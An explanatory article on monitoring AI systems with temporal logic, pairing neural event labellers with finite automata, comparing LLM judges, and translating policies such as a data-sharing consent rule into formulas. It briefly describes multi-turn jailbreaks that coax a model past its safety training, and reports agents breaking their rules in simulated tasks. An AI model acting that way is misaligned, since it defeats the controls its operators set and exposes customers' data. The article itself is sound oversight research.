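# Enforcing temporal rules on AI systems with a neural classifier and a finite automaton

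## Temporal rules, traces and the two-part monitor

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. An engineer writes a rule in a formal language, and a small program, the monitor, follows the system's actions as they happen and reports whether they still obey the rule. Researchers developed the method for conventional software and business processes, and now also apply it to AI systems. Ferrando (2025) gives the main reason in *Watchdogs and Oracles*. A language model's behaviour is partly random, its developers keep updating it, and its internal reasoning is opaque, so proving it safe before deployment is impractical, but its outward behaviour can still be inspected.

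Many rules a company might want to check are temporal, meaning that they concern the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives two examples: a shop's assistant must not ship a product before payment has cleared, and a bank's assistant must not process a transaction above $10,000 before a person has authorised it. Checking such rules involves two different tasks: recognising the events, which may be buried in free text, images or sensor readings, and tracking their order. A two-part monitor uses a neural network for the first task and a finite automaton for the second. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table for moving between them.

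### A rule that no single step can settle

Suppose a company's customer service assistant can call a tool that sends a customer's data to an outside firm, but may do so only while the customer's consent is in force. Whether it has followed this rule depends on three facts, each represented by a letter: *c* for "the customer gives consent", *w* for "the customer withdraws consent" and *s* for "the assistant shares the data".

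Software can read *s* exactly, because sharing goes through a tool call with a fixed name and fixed fields. Customers give and withdraw consent in their own words. The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* gives the example of a client who subscribes to an online newsletter, agrees to the profiling that comes with it, and a year later tells the publisher that they no longer want the newsletter. The publisher must then delete the profile, even though such a message need not contain the word "consent".

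Now suppose the company puts a filter on the tool that inspects each call in isolation. A call on Friday is allowed if the customer agreed on Monday, but the identical call is a breach if the customer then changed their mind on Wednesday. However accurately the filter classifies the call, it cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in earlier messages. An unordered record of past events would not help either. Sharing is forbidden if the customer consented and then withdrew consent, but permitted if they withdrew it and then consented again, even though both histories contain the same events.

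The same difficulty arises in multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a model past its safety training over several messages. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that each message and each reply may look harmless when read alone. The violation appears only when a reader combines the aim the user set earlier, the later follow-up and the help the model then gave.

### Traces, propositions and valuations

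A *trace* is the sequence of steps that the monitor checks against the rule. A step may be a dialogue turn, a tool call or a video frame. A *proposition* is a yes-or-no fact about one step, such as *w*. A *valuation* is the set of all propositions that are true at one step, and the rest are false. Three propositions allow eight valuations, from the empty set {} to {c, w, s}.

The temporal part of the monitor receives only the valuation, without the customer's wording, tone or reasons. The designer therefore has to choose propositions that capture everything relevant to the rule, and has to choose the steps with the same care. Li and colleagues count a user message and the model's reply as one step. If a customer withdraws consent and the assistant shares the data in its reply, the step's valuation is {w, s}, which doesn't record the order of the two events. The rule then has to specify how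 to treat such a step.

It also matters that *c* and *w* name events, such as "the customer withdraws consent", which is a fact about one message. Whether consent is in force is a conclusion from the whole history so far. If the classifier had to label this directly, it would do the temporal reasoning itself, and the automaton would only copy its output.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for writing rules about sequences. It uses the ordinary logical connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators that refer to other steps of the trace. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

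| Operator | Symbol | True at the present step when |
|---|---|---|
| always | G φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| eventually | F φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| next | X φ | there is a next step, and φ holds there |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
| weak until | φ W ψ | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at every step from now on |
| since | φ S ψ | ψ held now or earlier, and φ has held at every step after that, up to and including the present one |

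Some authors write □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X. The first five operators look forward. *Past-time LTL* uses operators that look back, and the most useful one here is *since*, written S. The formula φ S ψ is true at step *i* exactly when ψ is true at some step *j* ≤ *i* and φ is true at every step *k* with *j* < *k* ≤ *i*.

Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but conversations and tool sessions end. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi set out *LTLf*, which keeps the same formulas but interprets them over finite sequences. "Always" then means "at every step up to and including the last", and X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because no step follows.

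With *since* available, the consent rule is short:

**G(s → (¬w S c))**

The short formula means that, at every step, if the assistant shares the data, the customer has at some point given consent and has not withdrawn it since. Arfelt, Basin and Debois published a formula of this shape in *Monitoring the GDPR* before anyone applied it to chatbots. They wrote it for Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to withdraw consent "at any time". Their version also lets the organisation use data on some other legal ground, such as a contract, and it has variables for the person and the class of data, so one formula covers everybody. The short formula has no such variables, so it covers one customer and one kind of data, and a company would run a separate copy of the monitor for each combination.

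Arfelt and colleagues also give a weaker formula, for Article 6(1), which requires only that consent or another legal ground occurred *once* in the past. Applied to consent alone, that formula would let the assistant keep sharing after a withdrawal, because it lacks the stronger formula's "since".

The rule has an equivalent that uses only forward-looking operators:

**(¬s W c) ∧ G(w → (¬s W c))**

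The assistant shares nothing before the first consent, or after a withdrawal until the customer consents again. The *until* has to be weak because plain ¬s U c would also require the customer to consent eventually. An assistant that never shared anything about a customer who never consented would then break the rule.

The two forms agree. Suppose a trace breaks the version with *since*. Then at some step the assistant shares the data, and either no consent came at or before that step or a withdrawal came after the latest consent. The share therefore breaks ¬s W c, read from the start of the trace in the first case and from the step of that withdrawal in the second. By the same reasoning in reverse, a trace that breaks the forward-looking version also breaks the version with *since*.

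The backward-looking form is closer to how people state the rule, and it can also require less computation. Past-time formulas are sometimes exponentially shorter than their future-time equivalents, and *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) reports an exponential improvement in building the automaton from a formula that refers only to the past. The two styles can express the same properties of finite traces, but translating between them is computationally demanding, so the benefit comes from writing the rule in the past form from the start.

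### Five steps of a conversation

Take the trace {c}, {}, {w}, {}, {s}. The table follows the formula through it.

| Step | What happens | Valuation | ¬w S c | s → (¬w S c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer agrees to sharing | {c} | true | true |
| 2 | The customer asks about an invoice | {} | true | true |
| 3 | The customer takes the agreement back | {w} | false | true |
| 4 | The customer asks about opening hours | {} | false | true |
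| 5 | The assistant calls the sharing tool | {s} | false | **false** |

The assistant shares nothing in the first four steps, so the condition "if it shares, then …" holds trivially, even at steps 3 and 4, where consent is no longer in force. At step 5 the assistant shares, and the formula now requires a consent with no withdrawal after it. The customer consented only at step 1 and withdrew that consent at step 3, so the condition fails. Because G requires the condition to hold at every step, the whole trace breaks the rule. If the customer consents again at step 6, the assistant may share from then on, but step 5 remains a breach.

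The forward-looking version gives the same result. The withdrawal at step 3 starts a ban on *s* that only a new *c* can lift. The ban holds at steps 3 and 4, but *s* occurs at step 5 without a new *c*.

Small changes to the earlier steps reverse the verdict, even though step 5 stays the same. Removing *w* from step 3 makes the share comply with the rule, as does adding *c* to step 4. Swapping steps 1 and 3 also makes it comply, although the resulting trace, {w}, {}, {c}, {}, {s}, contains exactly the same events as the breach.

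A customer may also consent and withdraw within one message, as in "Yes, go ahead. Actually, no, leave it." The classifier might well report {c, w}. Under the definition of *since* above, the search for withdrawals begins one step *after* the consent, so consent counts as in force, which is surely wrong for this customer. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, use an "inclusive since", φ S (φ ∧ ψ), which also requires that no withdrawal occur at the step of the consent itself. With that change, consent no longer counts as in force, but this would be wrong for a customer who first says no and then agrees within the same message. Neither formula can recover the order of events within a single step, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which mistake is worse. For personal data, the inclusive version seems the safer default.

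### Safety and liveness

The consent rule is a *safety* rule, meaning that every violation of it is certain after some finite number of steps. In the trace above, the first five valuations are enough to establish the violation. The rule's formula has the form "always, some condition on the past", and *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that the properties of this form are exactly the safety properties.

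By contrast, the rule that the company must eventually acknowledge every complaint is a *liveness* rule. It requires something to happen eventually, so no unfinished trace can violate it. The formula is **G(p → F a)**, where *p* means "the customer makes a complaint" and *a* means "the company acknowledges it". If a complaint goes unanswered for a thousand steps, the rule has not been violated, because the acknowledgement could still come at the next step.

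Monitors therefore need a verdict for when it is too early to tell whether a rule holds. A running monitor has only a finite trace, which is the beginning of a longer one whose remainder is unknown, a point that *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) credits to Leucker and Schallhart. Alamdari and colleagues adopt a standard solution with three verdicts. The monitor reports "violated" if every possible continuation breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every possible continuation keeps it, and "undecided" otherwise. On the consent rule, this monitor stays undecided as long as the assistant complies, since a breach could always come later, and switches to "violated" at the first unlawful share. On the complaint rule, it stays undecided forever.

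One of two ways to get a definite answer about complaints is to wait for the trace to end and apply LTLf. If the session closes with a complaint outstanding, the rule is broken. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is a poor term for such cases, since the end of the trace settles whether the rule holds. They also show that some formulas change their meaning when the trace is finite. "Always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring on an endless sequence, but only that φ holds at the last step on a finite one. The complaint formula keeps its ordinary meaning.

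The other way is to add a deadline. For the right of access to one's own data, Arfelt and colleagues write that a request must lead to access within 30 days. If 30 days pass without access, no later event can undo the violation, so the deadline makes this a safety rule. Businesses that say "eventually" usually have a deadline in mind, and a monitor is far more useful if they state it.

### What the automaton does

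A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) is a finite set of states with a table that gives exactly one next state for each state and valuation. One state is the start state, and some states are *accepting*. The automaton reads the trace one valuation at a time, moving each time to the next state given in the table. It accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

The automaton for the complaint rule on finite traces needs only two states, "nothing outstanding" and "complaint outstanding". It starts in "nothing outstanding", the accepting state. From either state, a valuation that contains *a* leads to "nothing outstanding", and one that contains *p* without *a* leads to "complaint outstanding". A valuation that contains neither leaves the state unchanged. On the trace {p}, {}, {a}, {p}, the automaton moves to "complaint outstanding", stays there, returns to "nothing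 outstanding", and then moves to "complaint outstanding" again. If the session ends there, the automaton rejects the trace.

The automaton's only record of the past is its current state. It doesn't reprocess the conversation, so step 10,000 takes no more computation than step 1, but keeping only the state also limits which histories it can tell apart. After {p}, {p}, {a}, it reports nothing outstanding, though the customer complained twice and got one reply. This result is correct under the formula, which requires only that some acknowledgement follow each complaint. A company that wants a separate answer to each complaint has to write a different rule, for instance one with a variable for the complaint's reference number.

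Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. This is a theorem, so the automaton adds no errors of its own. The consent rule's automaton follows from the same theorem. Some DFAs, however, have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi note that no LTLf formula can check whether a trace has an even number of steps, though a DFA can.

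With the formulas above, an accepting state means that the trace obeys the rule. Li and colleagues instead write formulas for forbidden patterns, so in their system an accepting state raises the alarm.

### From tense logic to language models

The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced tense logic in the late 1950s to reason about statements whose truth changes with time. Pnueli (1977) largely brought it into computing with *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Until then, the theory of program correctness had dealt mainly with programs that start, compute a result and stop. Pnueli wanted a way to say that a program meant to keep running, such as an operating system, behaves correctly. He distinguished *invariance*, a property that holds throughout the run, from *eventuality*, a guarantee that one situation will eventually lead to another. These are the forerunners of the safety and liveness rules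 above. His example of eventuality was a system that grants every incoming request, which has the same form as the complaint rule.

Pnueli wanted to prove, before a program runs, that all its executions are correct. Runtime verification checks only the execution taking place, and it needs no model of the program's internals. An early example from NASA's Ames Research Center is Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, which describes an algorithm that turns a past-time formula into a monitoring program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Meanwhile, researchers in AI planning and business processes had been applying LTL to finite sequences with little discussion of what changes when a sequence ends. De Giacomo and Vardi took up that question in 2013.

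In this work, the propositions were mostly easy to obtain, such as whether a program variable is zero. But Arfelt and colleagues found that events like "revoke consent" rarely appear under that name in real company logs, so they had to transform the logs before checking them. Transforming a conversation in the same way requires understanding language.

### From raw events to an action

That is the reason for the extra component in a monitor for AI systems. The whole pipeline runs as follows:

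raw events → grounding layer → valuation → automaton → verdict → action

The *grounding layer* turns raw text, images or tool calls into valuations. In the consent example, a few lines of ordinary code do the easier part, which is to check the record of calls for the sharing tool and set *s*. A neural classifier or a language model does the harder part, which is to set *c* and *w* based on the customer's message. At step 3 the customer might write "please stop passing my details on", and the layer should output {w}. The automaton then changes state, but the verdict remains undecided because no one has shared anything yet. At step 5 the assistant proposes to call the tool, the layer outputs {s}, and the verdict becomes "violated".

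To prevent a breach, the monitor has to read the proposed call and hold it back until the automaton has updated its state. If it reads the call after the tool has run, it can only report the breach. Li and colleagues apply this to whole replies: their system keeps each candidate reply in a private buffer and releases it only if no forbidden pattern is complete. The same automata can also audit old transcripts. Hublet and colleagues further distinguish events that an enforcement program can suppress from events that it can only observe. The program can suppress data use but can only observe consent and withdrawal, which are the customer's own acts.

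Alamdari and colleagues divide the work similarly. Their system has a labeler that extracts propositions, a monitor that evaluates the formula, a predictor that estimates the risk of future violations and an intervenor that changes the AI system's inputs or replaces its outputs. The monitor rewrites the formula after each step instead of running an automaton, but the system still separates recognising events from reasoning about their order. They prove that the monitor's verdicts are sound, meaning that if it reports a violation, no continuation could have satisfied the rule. The theorem assumes a perfect labeler, one that never assigns a false proposition and never omits a relevant one. In the consent example, the tool interface nearly meets that assumption for *s*. Nothing guarantees it for *c* and *w*, and a single missed withdrawal can leave the automaton in a state that permits every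 later share.

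## How well language models track temporal rules unaided

A company that uses a language model to spot consents and withdrawals could instead give the same model the log and the rule in English, and ask whether the assistant broke the rule. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*. A judge needs no formula, list of propositions or automaton, so the two-part monitor is worth building only if judges often make mistakes about the order of events.

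Alamdari and colleagues tested judges on artificial traces, where the events were trivial to recognise and only their order mattered, and on logs of AI agents. They used seven models across their experiments: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. All date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since surpassed them.

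### Artificial traces

Each step of an artificial trace is a sentence about a random event with an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, such as a red oval beside a deer. Checking whether "deer" is true at a step takes almost no skill, so a wrong answer about the whole trace most likely comes from a failure to track the order. Because the events are random, the model also can't rely on the order in which events usually occur. In a log of real invoices, it could report that a payment followed an invoice without finding the payment.

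Without outside tools, the model read a complete trace and answered whether it satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which means event A happens and event B happens at some later step. Its automaton needs three states: waiting for A, waiting for B, and satisfied.

The complex rule has the shape of a branching tree. A trace must contain a fixed opening event, then four events each chosen from two options, and finally a fixed closing event. After the first choice, the two options depend on the previous choice. This gives 16 permitted sequences of six events each, and any number of other events may come in between. Several sequences can be partly complete at once, so an automaton has to record every branch that the trace has reached. If all the events in the tree are different, the smallest DFA for the rule has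 679 states: 677 for the possible combinations of branches reached before any sequence has completed its fourth choice, one for "waiting for the closing event", and one for "satisfied".

The table gives the results. "Frontier" models are the strongest ones in the test.

| What the experiment varied | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events | 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models slip from a gap of about 10 and fall close to guessing; frontier models stay accurate | Frontier models decline in a similar way; smaller models do no better than guessing |
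| Rules to check in one prompt | 1 to 20 | Accuracy falls, most clearly for smaller models | Frontier models decline too |
| Propositions per step | one described object to several | Smaller models decline; frontier models stay accurate | Frontier models decline too |

In the last row, each step described several numbered objects, each with its own animal, shape, colour and number, but the rule mentioned only certain objects. The others were distractions, just as most of a customer's message has nothing to do with consent.

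The experiments don't completely separate the causes. The traces grew longer as the gap widened, so the fall in the first row could come from the distance between events or from the amount of text. In the complex version of the second test, the gap between events was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with twenty. Distance may therefore explain some of the fall between one rule and five, but it cannot explain any further fall, because the gap shrinks beyond five rules.

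Ambiguous English could also have misled the models. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of rule, among them "an owl never appears" and a rule against green items between a fox and a star. They worded each rule informally, then precisely, and then precisely with the LTL formula attached. Neither change reliably improved accuracy across models and rules. Most of the failures seem to come from evaluating the rule, which a judge still has to do when it is given the formula.

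### Auditing the logs of agents

In the other set of experiments, AI agents were given rules to follow in three simulated environments and sometimes broke them. In IPC-Trucks, taken from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". In TextWorld, a text adventure, the agent cooks a meal under four rules, one of which forbids taking the knife unless the agent cuts something within the next four steps. In ScienceWorld, the agent measures temperatures under five rules, such as going through a door immediately after opening it.

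An auditor then had to find every violation in each log and attribute it to the right step. Alamdari and colleagues compared four methods:

- a judge that received only the log and the rules in English;
- a judge that also received one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule;
- a judge that received the examples and, for every step, a list of the propositions that were actually true;
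- a language model that only labelled the steps, with a temporal monitor doing the rest.

The monitor was a variant that restarts after each violation so that it can detect the next one. The score was F1, which combines *precision*, the share of an auditor's reports that are correct, and *recall*, the share of true cases it reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If an auditor makes ten reports, six of them correct, and there were twelve cases to find, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55.

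The labeller with the monitor had the highest F1 in all three environments. Small models used as labellers did better than the largest models used as judges. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate as a judge than a small model that only labelled steps, though it costs far more to run.

The labels themselves were of uneven quality. The table shows the share of propositions that each model labelled correctly.

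| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the trucks environment, models of very different sizes all got between 77% and 79% of the labels right, so the errors probably have little to do with ability. A more likely cause is that the text of a single action doesn't show whether a loading area is free, which depends on all the earlier loading and unloading. Even with more than one label in five wrong, the monitor beat every judge in this environment. This reflects how badly the judges did and is not a reason to trust a monitor with such inaccurate labels.

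Giving judges the correct labels, a list of the propositions true at each step, did not reliably raise their F1. This result bears most directly on the case for dividing the work between a classifier and an automaton. If judges failed mainly because they misread events, the labels should have helped a great deal. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that judges struggle to reason about order as well as to recognise events. That is probably right, but the labels also lengthened the prompt and added many facts to every step. The artificial traces had shown that extra facts can reduce a judge's accuracy, so the added facts may have offset some of the labels' benefit.

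Another reservation is that Alamdari and colleagues took the correct answers from the same monitor that their method uses, supplied with perfect labels by ordinary code that reads the simulator's state. Their method could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge also had to match the monitor's conventions. Suppose a rule says that an agent may load a package at most once, and the proposition "loaded" is true only at the step where the loading happens. After a second loading, the monitor reports a violation and starts afresh, so it treats a third loading as the first. A person who reads the rule in English would call the third loading another violation, and a judge that did so would lose points for a sensible answer. The artificial traces avoid this problem because the judge gives a single verdict on the complete trace, so they are stronger evidence that order itself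 causes difficulty.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A language model is a *transformer*, a neural network that passes a text through a fixed stack of layers and processes all positions in parallel. An automaton reads a log one step at a time, and a long log has far more steps than a transformer has layers, so it isn't obvious that a transformer can simulate an automaton.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can track any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length. Their construction treats each valuation as a table that gives the next state for every possible current state. Leaving the sharing aside, the consent rule has two states. The valuation {c} sends both to "in force", {w} sends both to "not in force", and {} leaves each unchanged. Two neighbouring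 tables combine into one, so {c} followed by {w} leads to "not in force" from either state. A network can combine steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and all later pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs until one table remains. Ten rounds of this cover 1,024 steps.

Many automata need even fewer layers. A 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes breaks automata down into basic parts. Liu and colleagues show that if the only parts are memories that an event can reset and counters that run in a cycle, a fixed number of layers is enough for traces of any length, though longer traces may need wider layers. This covers all automata for LTLf formulas, which need only the memories by a standard result of automata theory. Because they have no counters, no LTLf formula can check whether a trace has an even number of steps. For the consent rule, a single layer can find the most recent consent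 or withdrawal, which determines whether consent is in force.

Logicians have reached a similar conclusion. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Yang and Chiang that one idealised type of transformer can express everything in a version of LTL extended with counting. So at least one type of transformer can, in principle, track temporal rules.

A transformer probably cannot follow some sequences in a single pass. One example is a record of swaps among five objects, where the task is to work out where each object ends up. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for records of every length, unless two classes of computational problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when their gates can take majority votes, and NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the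 logarithm of the input's length. Most specialists expect the classes to differ. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place single-pass transformers inside TC⁰. But LTL cannot express rules about such swaps, so this limit doesn't explain why judges fail on the tree-shaped rule.

Part of the explanation may be that the theorems describe a network built for one known automaton, whereas a judge has to apply whatever rule appears in its prompt. The number of states also matters, because the network's width grows exponentially with it in the general fixed-depth construction. That width is practical for three states but not for 679, although a network designed for this particular tree could be far smaller.

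A network that could follow an automaton may still not learn to do so in training. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, to follow 19 different automata over random sequences of 100 steps. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same type. Accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences. It also dropped when the mix of events changed, for example in a task where the network had to say whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The networks had apparently learned to count all the 1s and then look up whether the total was odd, which fails for totals that were rare in training. The LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input one step at a time, stayed at 100% accuracy in the same tests.

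A judge may pass every test on conversations of ordinary length and then fail on an unusually long one. Both the small transformers and the commercial models began to fail as the traces grew, though the failures may have different causes, since only the small transformers had trained on a single artificial task.

### Writing the state down

A language model can write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and read them back before it answers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that how much this helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. If the number grows only logarithmically, the model gains little. If it grows linearly, the model has the capacity to recognise every regular language, so it can determine whether any given finite automaton would accept an input. With a polynomial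 number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which computer scientists usually regard as the efficiently solvable ones.

In the proportional case, a model tracking the consent rule writes "in force" or "not in force" after each message. It then needs only the last state it wrote and the new message to work out the next state, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one pass. Liu and colleagues trained their small transformers to write out the states in this way, with a bias towards recent positions, and the networks kept perfect accuracy on sequences longer than any in training.

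Alamdari and colleagues gave the models little room to write down the state as they worked through a trace. On the artificial traces, they asked for the single word "valid" or "invalid". In the audits, they asked for one line per action, with a verdict but no record of the state. A model with built-in reasoning could still work through a trace before replying, but they did not compare immediate answers with answers given after a full written record. That comparison would be the fairest test of an unaided judge, and keeping the record could well narrow the gap.

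A model that writes out each new state can write the wrong one, a mistake a DFA does not make. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed what transformers can express, but left open whether training produces models that use that ability reliably. If a model writes each new state correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under the consent rule, the next consent or withdrawal would overwrite a wrong state, but under a rule such as "load the package at most once", nothing would correct it.

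### The case for stronger judges

The experiments that expose judges' weaknesses also provide the strongest evidence in their favour. Frontier models from 2025 or earlier stayed accurate on the simple rule even with 1,000 steps between the two events. Many business rules are about as simple, such as requiring payment before shipping or authorisation before a large transfer. When Alamdari and colleagues later tested ways of preventing violations, they avoided using the most powerful models as agents because those would seldom have broken the rules. A company with one short rule and a current frontier model might find a judge good enough.

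Better design can also improve judges. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports that redesigned judges located 241 of the 281 errors (86%) that human annotators had marked in agents' logs, while the dataset's baseline judge located 138 (49%). The errors were of many kinds, not breaches of a fixed temporal rule, and the figures leave out false alarms. Still, the difference is large enough to show that one judge's poor score doesn't mean all judges would do poorly.

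Waiting for better models may not solve the problem, for two reasons. Real deployments tend to have many rules at once, which is one of the conditions under which accuracy fell. Newer models also still break rules in their own instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports policy conformance of 77.4% for unaided agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for those on GPT-5. These figures measure how well agents follow rules during a task, not how well they check someone else's log, but they give little reason to assume that the next model will need no check.

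Compute also matters when the monitor runs live. Over a 1,000-step session, a judge that rereads the whole log after every step processes 500,500 steps in total, while a labeller that needs only the newest step processes 1,000. The automaton adds one table lookup per step. The difference shrinks if the labeller needs earlier messages to understand the current one.

A more promising alternative is to have the language model write a program that checks the rule. Alamdari and colleagues list such code-based monitors as future work, and Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can already translate policies from English into the specification language of their enforcement system. Once written, the program tracks the order of events exactly, however long the log is. It still needs labels for anything that customers say in their own words, so the result is another two-part monitor. The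 model can still make mistakes, but in translating the rule rather than in tracking events. For example, a program that left the "since" out of the consent rule would run without errors but enforce the wrong rule.

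## Writing a policy as a temporal formula

A language model mistranslates the consent rule if it drops the "since". Often, though, the English is ambiguous and one sentence fits several formulas. The writer then has to decide which facts about a step matter, which fact triggers the rule, and what must hold at earlier or later steps. Policies tend to state the trigger clearly but don't specify exactly when the other conditions must hold.

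### One sentence, three formulas

The policy "Do not share data without consent" includes a trigger, *s*, and a condition, *c*, but doesn't specify how long each consent lasts, which leaves at least three reasonable readings. In the forward-looking style, the formula for each stricter reading adds one clause to the previous formula.

| Reading | How long a consent lasts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consent once | forever | ¬s W c |
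| Consent in force | until the customer withdraws it | (¬s W c) ∧ G(w → (¬s W c)) |
| Fresh consent | until the customer withdraws it or the assistant shares the data | (¬s W c) ∧ G(w → (¬s W c)) ∧ G(s → N(¬s W c)) |

The symbol N stands for *weak next*. N φ is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. The ordinary next, X, is always false at the last step, so if the rule used X, every session that ended with a share would break it, even if the customer had just agreed to the share.

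The trace {c}, {s}, {s}, {w}, {s} separates the three readings.

| Step | What happens | Consent once | Consent in force | Fresh consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer agrees | | | |
| 2 | The assistant shares the data | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | The assistant shares the data again | allowed | allowed | **breach** |
| 4 | The customer withdraws consent | | | |
| 5 | The assistant shares the data | allowed | **breach** | **breach** |

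Suppose a company has promised its customers that they can withdraw, but its engineer writes ¬s W c. The resulting automaton allows the share at step 5, and the customer's data goes to the outside firm. The automaton enforces the formula correctly, but the engineer left the right to withdraw out of the formula.

### How people misread the logic

A writer who knows which reading they want can still write a formula for a different one. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how this happens. They began the project after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed the mistake.

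They ran four rounds of surveys between 2020 and 2022. The first two involved 90 and 57 students on a university course in applied logic. The third involved 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped distinguish a slip from a misconception about the logic. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. From the second round on, they also decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

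People made errors in all three tasks, and the researchers' errors resembled the students'. Writing a formula from English caused the most errors. This task also matters most for a monitor, because the software enforces whatever formula it receives.

A translation can easily get the timing wrong, as with the survey's sentence "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true." A company might similarly write "if the customer ever withdraws consent, the data must always stay private". If w means that the customer withdraws consent and s means that the data is shared, the word-for-word translation is F w → G ¬s. Because G covers the whole trace from the first step, this formula makes a share on Monday a breach if the customer withdraws on Wednesday, even though the share was lawful at the time. The company more likely means G(w → G ¬s), which bans sharing only from the withdrawal onwards.

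All the students came from one course at one American university, taught by one of the investigators, and the researchers were unpaid volunteers. The study is therefore better evidence of which errors people make than of how often practising engineers would make them. But specialists made the same errors, which suggests that a short training course won't remove them.

### Three standards for a translation

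A language model can write the formula instead. There are three separate standards for its output:

- *Syntactic validity* means that the formula is well formed.
- *Consistency* means that at least one trace satisfies the formula, or satisfies all the formulas in a set of rules together.
- *Faithfulness* means that the formula is true on exactly the traces that the policy's author would accept.

Software can decide the first two exactly for LTL, but it cannot decide the third from the text alone, because a sentence can have several meanings and only the person who wrote it can say which was intended. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step, the next step or any later step.

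Their experiments with small open models show that formulas can be valid LTL far more often than they have the right meaning. On 70 requirements, Mistral-7B wrote valid LTL 10% of the time unaided. That rate rose to 92.8% when software restricted the output to LTL's grammar, supplied similar worked examples and returned parsing errors to the model. The share of formulas with the right meaning rose from 7.1% to only 38.5%.

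Consistency checks sometimes catch a mistranslation by luck. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three rules: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. No trace can satisfy all three, and the checker reported the conflict. They then reworded the second rule as "no request shall be granted", which the model mistranslated as "no request is ever made". The checker again reported a conflict, this time between the mistranslation and the third rule. Without the third rule, the mistranslation would have passed the check, because a trace with no requests satisfies the other two formulas.

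### Translation through an intermediate language

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, confine the neural network to one part of the translation and use exact methods for much of the rest:

1. A neural network reads the requirement, the name of the field it comes from and a definition of each proposition. It writes the rule in a restricted form of English with fixed keywords, such as "always" and "weakly until".
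2. A parser converts this text into LTL. Each keyword corresponds to one operator, so the conversion preserves the meaning of the restricted English.
3. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, checks that at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one trace breaks it.
4. If the parser or the check rejects the output, a repair program tries small edits, such as adding a missing bracket. It uses fixed rules first and then a second neural network. The system discards whatever it cannot repair.

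Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks in training, rewarding the network for formulas that passed. They tested the system on a held-out tenth of 218,871 pairs of requirements and formulas from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and financial transactions. Of all outputs, 93.7% were valid LTL, about 86% passed every check, and only 27.8% were logically equivalent to the reference formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they compared, reached 15.4% with five worked examples, but it dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

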